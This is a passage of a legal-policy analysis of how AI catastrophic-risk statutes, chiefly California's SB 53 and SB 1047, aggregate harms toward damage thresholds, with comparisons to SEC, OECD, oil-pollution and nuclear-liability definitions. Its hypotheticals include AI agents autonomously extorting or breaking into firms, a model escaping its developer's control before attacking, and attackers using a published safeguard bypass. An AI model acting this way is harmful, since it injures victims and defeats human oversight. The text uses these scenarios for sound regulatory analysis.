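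The Congressional Research Service, which does policy research for Congress, had to define a single incident when it counted mass shootings in a 2015 report on mass murder with firearms. Its working definition required four or more murders "within one event, and in one or more locations in close geographical proximity", so one event can cover more than one address. But the definition doesn't set a maximum distance or time, so it is unclear whether locations ten miles apart are close enough, or how many hours can pass between murders.

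Another part of title 28, section 540B, offers some support for the narrow reading. It defines serial killings separately, as three or more killings with common characteristics that suggest the same killer or killers. Congress evidently put killings on separate occasions in a different category from killings in a single incident. This doesn't settle the case of the ten-mile spree, because an hour's drive between two scenes may or may not make them separate occasions.

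Uncertainty about where one incident ends matters less in the federal statute than in SB 53. The federal definition of mass killings helps determine when the Attorney General may assist local police who ask for help with an investigation. But the same provision also allows assistance with violent acts and shootings in places of public use, regardless of the number of deaths. Officials will therefore often be able to help without deciding whether the deaths were part of one incident, whereas a developer has to decide which harms form one incident to know what to include in a catastrophic-risk assessment under SB 53.

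### Thirty extortions in five weeks

Suppose a criminal sets up an agent on a frontier model and tells it to make money. Without further supervision, the agent breaks into 30 firms over five weeks, threatens to publish their files and takes $40 million from each, for a total of $1.2 billion. Assume that the developer's decision to deploy the model materially contributed to the losses and that none of SB 53's exclusions applies.

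The agent's conduct qualifies under both texts. The July definition covered extortion "with limited human intervention", and the final September definition covers extortion with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision. The payments probably count under both. The July text referred to damage to "rights in money or property". The September text refers to damage to, or loss of, property, and money a firm pays to an extortionist is most naturally a loss of property. Lost sales while a firm's systems are down would be harder to include.

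Under the July text, the 30 extortions look like a single scheme or course of conduct because they have the same agent, instructions and method. Their total of $1.2 billion passes the threshold. Under the September text, the narrow reading gives 30 incidents of $40 million, each 4% of the threshold, while the broad reading still gives a total of $1.2 billion.

Changing the facts slightly can change the result:

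| What happens | July text | September text, narrow reading | September text, broad reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent breaks into 30 firms separately | Passes at $1.2 billion | Does not pass; $40 million each | Passes at $1.2 billion |
| One agent breaks into a shared supplier once and extorts its 30 customers | Passes at $1.2 billion | Probably passes, because all the losses arise from one break-in | Passes at $1.2 billion |
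| The model escapes its developer's control once, then extorts 30 firms | Passes at $1.2 billion | Arguably passes, because all the losses arise from one escape | Passes at $1.2 billion |
| Thirty unconnected criminals each use the model to extort one firm | Does not pass; $40 million each | Does not pass; $40 million each | Does not pass; $40 million each |

The supplier case is hard to reconcile with a focus on size alone, because the firms lose the same amount whether the agent reaches them through one break-in or 30. Thirty separate break-ins might be stronger evidence that the model is dangerous, since they show that it can get past many different defences, although one could argue that a single break-in with 30 victims is more alarming because defenders have only one chance to stop it.

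Even on the broad reading, a developer could avoid the threshold by showing that just five of the 30 extortions were separate from the rest. The threshold is *more than* $1 billion, and the other 25 extortions come to exactly that amount. If the agent stopped for ten days and then attacked the last five firms with new software, the developer could argue that a second incident had begun. This argument would be weaker under the July text, because a course of conduct can include a pause and a change of tools.

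The wording also affects how developers assess risk before release. Under the July text, a developer assessing extortion risk has to estimate how much an agent could collect in total before someone stopped it, whereas on the narrow reading of the September text, the developer estimates how much it could collect in one attack. No firm will pay more than it can afford, so the amount from one attack may stay far below $1 billion however capable the model becomes.

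### Arguments for the clause

The main argument for a single-incident clause is that it gives developers more certainty about whether the threshold has been met. A developer can often tell how much harm one attack caused, but it may not know whether the same people carried out two attacks. Criminals use false names, share software and copy each other's methods. Under a rule that depends on connections between attacks, the developer would have to investigate people it may never identify, and a state agency might later disagree with its conclusions.

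This advantage is real for a bombing or a single release of malware, but much smaller for the 30 extortions, because the dispute about whether the attacks are connected becomes a dispute about whether they are one incident. Summaries of the bill can easily omit the single-incident rule. Anthropic's letter supporting the bill, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reprinted in September, describes catastrophic risks as those that could contribute to "a mass casualty incident or substantial monetary damages". In that description, only the casualties have to come from an incident.

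Supporters can also argue that a law about catastrophes should concentrate on sudden disasters. A sudden disaster may leave officials no time to react, while a series of thefts gives police, banks and the developer a chance to intervene after the first few. Counting ordinary crimes together could distract developers from sudden disasters.

But the July wording already had a demanding threshold. In their analysis that month, staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that it would capture "only the most dire situations", even though the definition then included schemes and courses of conduct. When an Assembly member asked Wiener at the September hearing about the worst scenarios he had in mind, his examples included models that help shut down the banking system or electric grid, and "cyber crimes that affect a huge number of people and create huge damages". A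 grid failure could easily be one incident, but crime on that scale could just as well consist of thousands of small ones.

Wiener's other example at the hearing gives supporters of the clause a better argument. He mentioned models that had tried to get children to commit suicide, called this catastrophic for the family, and added that it "may or may not fall into the definitions in this bill". A law that adds up all deaths connected with chatbots would have a different purpose from one about weapons and loss of control. A single-incident clause keeps these purposes separate, although the conduct list in this bill probably already does so for the most part.

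The single-incident clause also makes compliance easier, because a developer only has to estimate the chance of one very large loss. It doesn't have to estimate how many attacks an agent will make, how long the agent will run, or whether a failure at one victim makes failures at others more likely. Those estimates are difficult, and developers could produce very different numbers from the same evidence.

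The cost of estimating a campaign's total harm would fall mainly on large developers. These companies also have the best evidence, including records of which accounts used the model and, in some cases, what the agents did. If estimating is difficult, a legislature could accept a range or a written explanation instead of one figure, which would be a better response than leaving campaigns out altogether.

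### Arguments against the clause

The most serious objection to requiring a single incident is that the clause can miss large campaigns made up of small attacks. AI agents make this problem worse because they can repeat an attack with little effort. A human gang might need months to rob 30 firms and might stop after the first big payment, but an agent can attack many firms at once and continue without rest. If each loss stays small, better automation can multiply the total loss without any single attack passing the threshold.

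Even if the clause excludes an extortion campaign, extortion is still a crime, and victims may be able to sue the people who set up the agent. The developer may also have to report a related event under a part of SB 53 that has no $1 billion threshold. These are good reasons not to treat every missed campaign as a failure of SB 53. But criminal law mostly applies after the first victims have lost money, and it doesn't require the developer to plan for the campaign. SB 53's framework and assessment duties are supposed to require that planning.

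Another objection is that if a campaign of 30 attacks has heavier consequences than 30 separate attacks, the developer has an incentive to describe them as separate. The developer writes its own risk assessments and is the first to decide whether an event has passed the threshold. It could describe the attacks as separate without inventing any facts, for example by opening a new investigation for each victim or choosing not to look for the account that connects them.

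SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But according to the committee's September analysis, the prohibition doesn't apply to statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. Because "incident" is undefined and the narrow reading is probably correct, calling the 30 attacks separate incidents would usually be reasonable. A regulator would have little chance of punishing the developer for that description alone.

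Other counting rules also give developers a reason to describe related harms as separate. If a law adds up the harm from attacks by the same attacker, the developer has a reason to question whether there was only one attacker. But it would then have to dispute evidence such as shared accounts and payment addresses. Under the narrow reading of a single-incident clause, the developer's description is easier to defend, because it can accept all of that evidence and still say that there were 30 incidents.

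Despite these objections, the single-incident clause suits a biological release or an explosion, because "arising from" covers harm that appears later. It works less well for cyberattacks, theft and extortion, where whether the harms are counted together depends too much on how the attacker reaches each victim.

### Writing a clearer clause

A drafter who keeps the single-incident clause can remove much of the uncertainty by defining "incident". A definition for the narrow reading could be:

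> "Incident" means one act and all harm resulting from it, whenever and wherever the harm occurs. Separate attacks are separate incidents even if the same person or model carries them out.

A single-incident requirement would cover the malware that hits 2,000 companies and the break-in at the shared supplier, but not the 30 separate extortions. The law would still need to specify how to treat escapes, because a model that evades control and then attacks 30 firms could be seen as committing one act or 30. A law concerned with loss of control would do better to count all harm resulting from the escape. Otherwise, the developer could treat an escaped model's attacks, the most worrying version of the campaign, as 30 ordinary crimes.

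A time limit works better as an extra condition on attacks that are already connected in some other way than as the only test of a single incident. If a law treated all attacks within 72 hours as one incident, it could combine unrelated attacks, and it would never combine attacks in the same campaign that were four days apart.

To get the broad reading, a drafter could restore the July wording, "scheme, or course of conduct", or define "incident" to include a connected campaign. The July wording is clearer because it makes it obvious that the law adds separate attacks together, but it doesn't specify how closely they must be connected. Thirty extortions by one agent in five weeks would clearly count as connected. It is less clear whether the law should add in an attack by the same agent a year later, with a new owner and a different method.

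## Adding "series of" or "related incidents"

A drafter can add up the harm from separate attacks with a series clause, which usually contains the words "series of" or "related incidents". SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, had such a clause, but only for one type of harm.

SB 1047 required developers to guard against critical harm, and four types of harm qualified:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that causes mass casualties;
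- cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- crimes by a model acting with little or no human supervision;
- other grave harms of comparable severity.

For cyberattacks and crimes, the property threshold was at least $500 million in damage, so exactly $500 million was enough.

### Two versions of SB 1047

The April 8 version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure "via a single incident or multiple related incidents". The next item covered damage by a model that "autonomously engages in conduct" that would violate the Penal Code if a human did it. That item had the same $500 million threshold but no wording about incidents.

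In June, an intermediate version appeared in *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), a staff analysis from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. This version covered cyberattack damage "occurring either in a single incident or over multiple related incidents". Staff explained many of the June amendments, including new audits and a simpler definition of "developer", but not this wording or why it applied only to cyberattacks.

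The final version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which both houses passed in late August, covered a "cyberattack or series of cyberattacks" on critical infrastructure if a model carried it out or gave precise instructions for it. The item on crimes still had no "series of" wording, although drafters had rewritten it at least three times since April. They first required bodily harm, theft or damage to property, then limited the item to serious or violent felonies, and later extended it to any Penal Code crime that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence.

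The August wording also required one model to carry out the series of attacks or give instructions for it. If a gang used instructions from one company's model to attack a water utility and from a rival's model to attack a port, the August text would probably not count both attacks against either model. The April text had no equivalent wording, but it also concerned the harm that a single model could enable, so the practical difference may be small.

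### Three attacks and three thefts

Suppose an attacker follows a model's precise instructions and, in one month, causes $200 million in damage to each of a water utility, a power company and a port. Each loss alone is below SB 1047's $500 million threshold. Under either version, the three attacks would almost certainly count together, as related incidents or as a series, and their $600 million total would be a critical harm.

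Suppose an agent running on the same model, with almost no human supervision, steals $200 million from each of three property developers in one month. The total is again $600 million, but neither version specifies whether to add the thefts together. The answer could determine whether the company may release the model, since the enrolled bill prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

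| Three losses of $200 million | April text | August text |
|---|---|---|
| One attacker hits three infrastructure companies in a month | Passes at $600 million | Passes at $600 million |
| Three unconnected attackers each hit one infrastructure company, a year apart | Passes only if using the same model makes the attacks "related" | Passes only if three unconnected attacks are a "series" |
| One agent steals from three property developers in a month | Unclear | Unclear |
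| One agent hits two infrastructure companies and steals from a property developer | Does not pass; $400 million and $200 million | Does not pass; $400 million and $200 million |

The last row assumes that damage can't be added across the bill's categories. It shows a second effect of placing a series clause inside one category. Even a campaign by one agent with one plan can fall short of the threshold if the agent commits different kinds of crimes.

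Whether the thefts count also depends on the victims' line of business. The bill's definition of critical infrastructure included systems whose loss would have a debilitating effect on economic security in the state, which could well include a large bank's network. If the agent hacked three such banks instead of three property developers, the thefts might qualify as a series of cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and the $600 million would count.

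### Reading the silence on crimes

The first argument for counting the thefts separately is that neighbouring items in the definition are worded differently. When a legislature includes words in one part of a definition and omits them from the next, courts often presume that it did so deliberately. The difference remained through at least three rewrites of the item on crimes, so it is less likely to be an oversight than it would be in a first draft. The August text also refers to conduct that would be "a crime", in the singular.

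The April bill's definition of a safety incident also supports this reading. It included a model "autonomously engaging in a sustained sequence of unsafe behavior", so the drafters had wording for repeated acts by a model but did not use it in the item on crimes.

It could also make sense to treat infrastructure differently because a second attack can do more damage when the first has already weakened the system, for example if a water utility loses its pumps while the power is out. Thefts from unrelated companies don't usually make each other worse. No committee gave this reason, though.

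Arguably, the damage from the thefts can be added together, because nothing in the item on crimes requires counting each theft separately. The item does not use the words "incident" or "single". It refers to damage that results from a model "engaging in conduct", and conduct can consist of one act or many. Courts also commonly read a singular noun in a statute as including the plural, so the phrase "a crime" is weak evidence against this reading.

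On this view, some harm from separate cyberattacks could be added together even without the words "related incidents" or "series", because the cyberattack item already used the plural "cyberattacks". The extra words could have limited that addition by excluding attacks with no connection to each other. If so, because the item on crimes lacks those words, all the damage from a model's crimes would count, whether or not the crimes were related.

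The disagreement is therefore about what the item would mean without any counting words. Counting each event separately by default would be the strictest rule available, while adding events together by default would be one of the loosest, close to a running total for the model. A drafter who leaves the words out of one category cannot be sure which default will apply.

The better reading is to add the harms from the three thefts together, because one agent working through a list of targets is naturally one course of behaviour, and nothing in the item's wording splits it up. The argument is much weaker for thefts by three customers' agents in different years, where "conduct" would have to cover everything the model ever did. The bill was vetoed, so no court will decide the question.

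If SB 1047's item on crimes excludes the thefts, its last category, other grave harms of comparable severity, may not cover them either. A court would hesitate to use a general category to include what a specific one excludes. The category also requires a harm to "public safety and security", and three thefts from property developers may not be one.

Readers at the time did not always notice that the series clause had a limited reach. *Guide to SB 1047*, a detailed commentary on the August amendments by the blogger thezvi, described critical harm as $500 million in damages "from related incidents, or mass casualties". That summary applies the link to crimes as well as cyberattacks, and it uses the older word "related" although the bill by then used "series". The Senate Judiciary Committee's summary of the March version, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems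 Act* (2024), lists both kinds of $500 million damage without mentioning incidents, which is either the opposite simplification or a sign that the version it describes had no series clause.

### What "series" leaves open

"Series" makes it clear that more than one attack can count, but without a definition it leaves four questions.

A "series" usually means things that happen one after another. If three separate teams attack three hospitals at the same minute, a developer could argue that the attacks are not a series because they are simultaneous. A court would probably reject this argument, since it would make coordinated attacks count for less than the same attacks spread over time, but adding "whether simultaneous or successive" to the law would rule it out.

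Two attacks that each cause $300 million in damage would together exceed SB 1047's threshold. Some people would call two attacks a series, while others would expect at least three. A law can remove this ambiguity by specifying "two or more" incidents.

The word "series" doesn't limit how much time can pass between incidents. Attacks on Monday and Thursday can easily form a series, and attacks in January and the following December might too, if the attacker spent the months between preparing. The longer the gap, the more other evidence of a connection matters.

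**Actor.** In ordinary usage, several similar events reasonably close together can be a series even if different people caused them. A newspaper can report a series of burglaries before anyone knows whether one burglar committed them all. Thirty unconnected criminals who each use a model for one extortion might therefore produce a series, which would defeat the purpose of requiring a link between the incidents. SB 1047's requirement that one model conduct or instruct the series does not solve this, because all thirty criminals could be using the same model.

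The deleted California wording "scheme, or course of conduct" does better on the last question because both terms suggest a common plan or a continuing actor, while "series" suggests little more than repetition.

### What "related" leaves open

"Related" requires a connection but doesn't specify what kind. Two cyberattacks can share an attacker, victim, method, software flaw, purpose or AI model, or just happen in the same week. Almost any two attacks are related in some respect, so the word excludes few attacks until someone chooses which connections count.

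Suppose four attacks on infrastructure each cost $200 million, and in each the attacker follows precise instructions from the same model.

| Attack | Attacker | How the attacker got in | Month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water utility | Gang X | Flaw in billing software | January |
| Power company | Gang X | Stolen password | February |
| Gas company | Gang Y | Flaw in billing software | March |
| Port | Gang X | Flaw in billing software | December |

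Whether the attacks pass the $500 million threshold depends on the meaning of "related":

| Meaning of "related" | Attacks that count together | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Same attacker | Water, power, port | Passes at $600 million |
| Same flaw | Water, gas, port | Passes at $600 million |
| Same attacker and same flaw | Water, port | Does not pass; $400 million |
| Same attacker within six months | Water, power | Does not pass; $400 million |
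| Same model | All four | Passes at $800 million |

A developer and a regulator could agree on every fact in the first table and still disagree about the result, because the developer would favour a definition with two conditions and the regulator would favour one with a single broad condition.

If the law accepts more than one kind of link, the total can also depend on how many of the other attacks each one must be linked to. Suppose attacks are related if they have either the same attacker or the same flaw, and only the first three have happened. The water attack is linked to the power attack through Gang X and to the gas attack through the billing software, but the power and gas attacks aren't linked to each other. If each attack only needs a link to one other attack in the group, all three count and the total is $600 million. If each attack needs a link to every other, the largest group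 has two attacks and the total is $400 million.

Links of the first kind can form long chains. Suppose a gang attacks ten companies, one of them through a flaw that a second gang also uses, and the second gang has a hundred other victims. A rule that allows chains could count the harm to all of these victims towards one total. That is too broad for finding one dangerous campaign, although it might suit a study of how a flaw spread. Requiring a link between every pair of attacks prevents this but takes more work. A simpler solution is to require all the attacks to share one specified link, such as the attacker.

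Using both words, as in "a series of related attacks", reduces over-inclusion somewhat. It excludes repeated but unconnected events, and perhaps connected events that don't form a sequence. It still doesn't answer the main question of how the attacks must be related.

### The SEC's rule on cyber incidents

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what public companies tell investors, faced the same question for cyberattacks. Its rules require disclosure when an incident is material, meaning roughly that a reasonable shareholder would probably consider it important, rather than when it passes a fixed threshold like $500 million. But a company could still avoid disclosure by treating one damaging campaign as many small incidents.

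#### The 2022 proposal

The SEC (2022) proposed two duties. The first would require a company to report a material cyber incident on Form 8-K, a short public filing about a major event, within four business days of deciding that the incident was material. The proposal defined an incident in the singular, as "an unauthorized occurrence" that endangers the company's systems or data.

The second duty, Item 106(d)(2), covered incidents that were each too small to report. If a series of them became material in the aggregate, the company would have to disclose them in its next quarterly or annual report. The company would give the dates of discovery, the nature of the incidents, any theft or alteration of data, the effect on its operations and the state of any repairs. The agency gave the example of one attacker who makes many smaller but continuous attacks, "related in time and form", on the same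 company.

The duty's text referred to a series of incidents. The explanation added that companies would need to analyze "related" incidents individually and together, but it did not define "related".

#### The objections

According to the SEC's final rule (2023), many companies and trade groups objected. They argued that a large company has too many minor security events to report them all to senior management, and that keeping and analyzing records of past events would cost too much. Others could accept the idea but wanted guidance on which incidents to combine and over what period. R Street, a think tank that supported adding incidents together, warned that a strict reading could lead to so many reports that shareholders would learn nothing from them.

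Commenters suggested several ways to make the duty narrower:

- One would have counted incidents as related if they had the same attacker or exploited the same vulnerability.
- The accounting firm Ernst & Young suggested attacks on the same systems, processes or controls within a set period.
- Two others proposed looking back only one year or two years.

These suggestions would have produced quite different totals. If one intruder commits ten small thefts from a company through ten different systems, the first test adds all ten and Ernst & Young's may add none. If ten intruders attack one payment system with ten different methods, the results are reversed.

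One supporter argued that adding incidents together is especially necessary against well-funded intruders. Such an intruder may take a company's designs a few files at a time for months, so that no single theft looks serious.

#### The 2023 definition

The SEC dropped Item 106(d)(2), agreeing that it was vague and could force companies to monitor every minor event. But it included related events in the definition of a cybersecurity incident. According to JD Supra's summary of the final rule, *SEC Adopts New Rule on Cybersecurity*, an incident is now "an unauthorized occurrence, or a series of related unauthorized occurrences", that endangers information systems or the data on them.

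Companies therefore still had to combine some incidents, as the law firm Cooley's *SEC Adopts Comprehensive Cybersecurity Disclosure Requirements* (2023) pointed out. The final rule may also have tightened the deadline. Under the proposal, companies would have disclosed a group of small incidents in their next periodic report, but the final rule counts a material series as an incident, which they must report on Form 8-K within four business days of deciding that it is material.

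The SEC gave two examples of a series that could require a report. In one, the example from 2022, a single attacker makes many small attacks on one company. In the other, several attackers exploit the same vulnerability and together seriously disrupt the company's business. So incidents can be related by a shared attacker or a shared vulnerability, and the attackers need not know each other. The SEC did not adopt a one-year or two-year limit.

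It also explained the duty from the point of view of a company that finds it has suffered material harm from what looks like a series of intrusions. The company can't avoid reporting by dividing the harm among the intrusions. This is easier to follow than a duty to review every minor event in case the total becomes material, because the company starts from a serious effect and looks for its causes. But the company may still need to record small intrusions, because without those records it may never discover the effect.

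#### What carries over to AI laws

The 2023 definition helps drafters because it changes the meaning of "incident" instead of adding a new duty to count related harms. A legislature could keep the phrase "single incident" from the three state laws and define an incident to include a series of related events. The new definition would apply to every kind of harm and conduct those laws list, so it would avoid the gap in SB 1047 between cyberattacks and crimes.

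But three features of the SEC's rule make a loose word like "related" safer there than in an AI law. First, both of the agency's examples concern attacks on one company, and the rule measures what matters to that company's investors, while an AI law has no such limit unless its drafter includes one. Under the SEC's rule, the water utility, power company and port would each assess their own $200 million loss, and nobody would add up the $600 million.

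The reporting company also has better evidence than an AI developer does, because it is the victim and can look at its own systems and accounts. A developer may know that a user asked for attack instructions without knowing which companies suffered losses or how large those losses were.

Materiality is also flexible. When the connection between two intrusions is doubtful, a company can consider how serious each one is and whether investors would want to know about either. Under a fixed threshold, counting a $200 million attack that may not be related can raise the total from $400 million to $600 million and change the legal result. In its 2022 proposal, the SEC asked whether a numerical trigger, such as a percentage of revenue, would be better than materiality. Disputes about whether incidents were "related" would have mattered more under a numerical trigger.

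### The OECD definition

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body whose AI definitions many governments borrow, also includes a "series of events" in its 2024 definition of an AI incident. The definition covers an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems directly or indirectly leads to certain harms, including injury to people, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment.

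This definition is meant to help governments record and compare incidents, so it has no minimum number of deaths or dollars. It also doesn't need a strict test for whether harms are related. If one database lists a group of thefts as one incident and another lists them as three, their statistics will differ, but nobody gains or loses a legal right.

A drafter could easily import the OECD's definition of an incident into a law that does have a threshold. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of SB 1047 already listed the OECD's definition of an AI system among the leading ones. If a law counted harm from "a single incident" and used the OECD's definition of an incident, it would cover a series of events with almost no limit on which events belong to the series. The events would only have to lead to harm of a listed kind, and they could even involve different companies' models.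 A law with a $1 billion threshold would therefore need to add a requirement that the events be linked to one another.

### Linking words a drafter could add

Each of the following additions answers a question that "series" or "related" leaves open. Most reduce one kind of error and increase the other.

| Words to add | Error they reduce | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "two or more" | Under-inclusion: a pair of large attacks does not count | Two unconnected attacks may count if there is no other link |
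| "whether simultaneous or successive" | Under-inclusion: a coordinated strike is not a "series" | Very little |
| "by the same person or persons acting together" | Over-inclusion: unconnected criminals count together | Attacks by unidentified people may not count |
| "exploiting the same vulnerability" | Under-inclusion: several attackers use one weakness | An attacker who changes methods splits the total |
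| "against the same victim" | Over-inclusion: losses across the economy count together | Thirty extortions of thirty firms stay separate |
| "no more than 60 days apart" | Over-inclusion: old attacks stay in the total | An attacker or agent that pauses for 61 days starts a new count |

The words "exploiting the same vulnerability" already come close to wording based on a shared origin, which raises its own questions about how far back to trace a cause. The other links can go into a definition that works with the existing state thresholds:

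> In the definition of catastrophic risk, "incident" includes two or more simultaneous or successive events if no more than 60 days separate each event from the next and either (1) the same person, or persons acting together, caused all of them, or (2) the same AI agent, including its copies, carried out all of them under the same instructions or after evading human control.

The opening words prevent the definition from applying to other uses of "incident" in the law, such as the separate list of events that a developer must report. The definition offers (1) and (2) as alternatives because an agent can commit thirty extortions on one instruction from its owner, or escape and commit them without any instruction. In both cases the losses would count together, and at $40 million per extortion they would total $1.2 billion. Thirty criminals with separate agents would count as thirty incidents,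 and twelve customers whose agents each commit one theft over three years would count as twelve.

Some cases would remain hard. If investigators never identify the attackers, a regulator may be unable to prove that they acted together. If an agent's owner changes its instructions every week, each change might start a new group under (2), although the owner's role would usually keep the attacks together under (1). Because the 60 days run from each event to the next, a campaign with one attack every eight weeks could continue for years as a single incident. A drafter who finds that too broad can limit the whole period, for example by counting only losses within twelve months of the first event.

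## Joining harms that share a cause

A common-cause clause adds together harms that come from the same source, even if different people caused them on different days. Oil-pollution and nuclear-liability laws have used such clauses for decades, defining an incident as an "occurrence or series of occurrences having the same origin".

### The formula in oil and nuclear law

The formula appears in the US Oil Pollution Act at 33 U.S.C. 2701(14), as printed in the 2010 US Code from the GPO, the federal government's publisher. It is also in Article I(8) of the *1992 Civil Liability Convention*, a treaty on spills from tankers. For nuclear accidents, the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Paris Convention on Third Party Liability in the Field of Nuclear Energy* (2022), an unofficial consolidated text of a treaty among mostly European countries, has it in Article 1(a)(i).

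| Law | What the occurrences must lead to | What depends on the number of incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Oil Pollution Act | A discharge of oil, or a substantial threat of one | The limit on what the ship's owner or operator pays |
| 1992 Civil Liability Convention | Pollution damage, or a grave and imminent threat of it | The limit on what the shipowner pays |
| Paris Convention | Nuclear damage | The amount of liability that a nuclear operator must bear and insure |

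The US definition also says that an incident can involve "one or more vessels, facilities, or any combination thereof". The other two definitions have no similar wording.

In all three schemes, the formula determines how much money is available. The Paris Convention requires countries to make a nuclear operator liable for at least €700 million per incident, with lower minimums for low-risk sites and transport. Suppose a country caps liability at €700 million per incident, and a plant releases radiation twice, causing €500 million of damage each time. The operator owes €700 million if the releases count as one incident, but the full €1 billion if they count as two, because the damage from each is below the cap.

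Compensation for oil spills works in a similar way, with public or industry-financed funds covering costs above the owner's liability limit. The NPFC, the Coast Guard office that runs the US fund, offered one group of claimants about $5.5 million for costs above their limit. For tanker spills elsewhere, the intergovernmental IOPC Funds pay victims what the shipowner doesn't. Their booklet gives a maximum of 750 million Special Drawing Rights (an International Monetary Fund currency unit) per incident in countries with the highest level of cover.

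Joining losses therefore tends to help the company and hurt the victims in these schemes, but it hurts the company under an AI law that imposes duties above $1 billion. If a court reads "same origin" narrowly so that oil-spill victims can recover more, the same reading applied to an AI law would let more developers stay below the threshold. The closest AI equivalent to the oil and nuclear schemes is the liability shield in Illinois's SB 3444, where a larger total can also cost victims money.

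The formula also has uses beyond compensation. A 1990 convention on responding to oil spills uses it to define an event that requires emergency action, according to *Oil Pollution Incident*, an entry in the IADC Lexicon, a drilling-industry glossary.

### How officials have read "same origin"

The countries in the Paris Convention adopted an official explanation of the amended treaty in 2016. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Exposé des Motifs of the Paris Convention* (2020) contains the text. Under this explanation, for example, an uncontrolled release of radiation that stops and starts again is still one nuclear incident if its origin lies in "one single phenomenon".

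This reading settles a question that "single incident" leaves open. If an AI agent extorts 25 firms, stops for ten days and then extorts five more, the pause alone doesn't create a second incident. But the occurrences in a series must both share an origin and happen "within a certain period of time", which the explanation doesn't define. A long enough pause would therefore create a second incident.

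According to the explanation, any occurrence that causes nuclear damage counts as an incident, even if it is not accidental or extraordinary. If the same approach were applied to AI, harms could have a common origin even if the model worked exactly as its developer intended.

A case from the Black Sea suggests a narrower approach. On December 15, 2024, a severe storm damaged two Russian oil tankers near the Kerch Strait, and both leaked oil. The Disasters Charter's *Oil spill in Russian Federation*, a summary by a group that provides satellite images after disasters, treats the leaks as one spill, but a note by the IOPC Funds (2025) records "two new incidents". The storm was arguably one phenomenon and the origin of both leaks, so a broad reading would have counted a single incident. The note is only weak evidence, because it was a notice to member states rather than a ruling and gives no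 reason for its count. Still, it suggests that a shared background condition may not be enough to join harms into one incident.

#### A more precise version in UK law

The UK's *Nuclear Installations Act 1965* joins a succession of occurrences if they are all attributable to "a particular happening on a particular relevant site", or to a particular operation carried out there from time to time. For nuclear material in transit, the occurrences must come from one happening during one journey. The Act does not use the word "origin".

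Suppose a cracked pipe leaks three times at one plant. The leaks count together because they come from one happening on one site. If pumps of the same faulty design fail at two plants, the failures count separately. Under a test that says only "same origin", someone could argue that the pump failures count together because they share a faulty design.

The operation rule is looser. If a plant vents a tank every month and each venting causes a little damage, the damage can count together even though nothing new went wrong. The Act has a separate definition of "event" for certain provisions, which keeps the rule about a particular happening but omits the operation rule. Drafters of AI laws should omit it too, because running a popular model is a continuous operation and the rule would join nearly all the harm the model causes.

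Under the Act, if nuclear material stays somewhere because of an earlier occurrence, neither its presence nor its later effects also count as a separate occurrence. An AI law could use the same rule for malware. If an agent leaves malware in a hospital's network that destroys records a month later, the damage would count as part of the original break-in.

### Possible origins of AI harm

A nuclear leak usually starts at a physical point on a licensed site, while an AI attack has more possible starting points, which are less obvious. The attack may depend on the model's weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine how the model behaves), a flaw in the safeguards, an incorrect setting and the person who ordered the attack.

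| Possible origin | Harms it joins | When the total stops growing |
|---|---|---|
| Same weights | All harm involving the model | When nobody uses the model any more |
| Same defect | Harm to which one faulty behaviour contributed | When the developer corrects the behaviour |
| Same published bypass | Attacks by anyone who uses one method of getting past the safeguards | When the safeguards block the method |
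| Same misconfiguration | Harm that one wrong setting made possible | When someone corrects the setting |
| Same instruction | Everything that agents do under one order | When the agents finish or someone stops them |
| Same attacker | Attacks by one person or group, by any method | When the attacker stops |

Three of these origins are faults that a developer can often correct: a defect, a bypass and a misconfiguration. That is a good reason to join the harms each one causes, because the developer can limit the total by fixing the fault quickly. If the developer closes a bypass in a day instead of a month, the law counts a day of attacks instead of a month's.

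The same feature makes a cause clause useful before release. A developer can roughly estimate the harm from one bypass as

H = L × r × t,

where L is the average loss per attack, r is the number of attacks per week and t is the number of weeks before the bypass stops working. With losses of $150 million and two attacks a week, a developer that needs four weeks to respond faces a total of $1.2 billion. If it responds in three weeks, the total is $900 million. Under a single-incident clause, the response time makes no difference.

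This limit is much weaker if the developer has published the weights. People can keep running an old copy with the bypass intact, so the total harm may grow for years. A law that covers such models needs to set a time limit as well as require a shared cause.

### Twelve intrusions

Suppose agents running on one frontier model break into twelve companies over four months and destroy $150 million of property at each. No human supervises the agents, and the developer's deployment of the model contributed materially to every loss. The intrusions differ in other ways:

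| Intrusions | Attacker | How the attacker got past the safeguards | How the agent got in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | Gang A | Bypass posted on a public forum | One break-in at a shared supplier |
| 4 and 5 | Gang A | The same bypass | Separate break-ins |
| 6 to 8 | Three people who copied the bypass | The same bypass | Separate break-ins |
| 9 to 12 | Four other people | No bypass; each falsely claimed to be testing the company's security | Separate break-ins |

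With a threshold of more than $1 billion, the level of cause decides the result:

| What the intrusions must share | Intrusions that count together | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 12 | $1.8 billion | Passes |
| Bypass | 8 | $1.2 billion | Passes |
| Attacker | 5 | $750 million | Does not pass |
| One connected intrusion | 3 | $450 million | Does not pass |

"Same origin" could describe any of these rows. A regulator would say that the attacks originated in the model or the bypass, the developer would say that they originated in a break-in, and both would be using the word correctly. The official reading of the Paris Convention narrows the choice only a little. The break-in at the supplier is clearly "one single phenomenon", and the spread of a bypass might be. A model is more naturally called a thing, but its public release could be a phenomenon.

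The bypass total could also fall below $1 billion, because it takes seven intrusions to pass that amount and only eight used the bypass. If the developer shows that two of the three copiers had found a different way past the safeguards, the total falls to $900 million.

### Too broad and too strict

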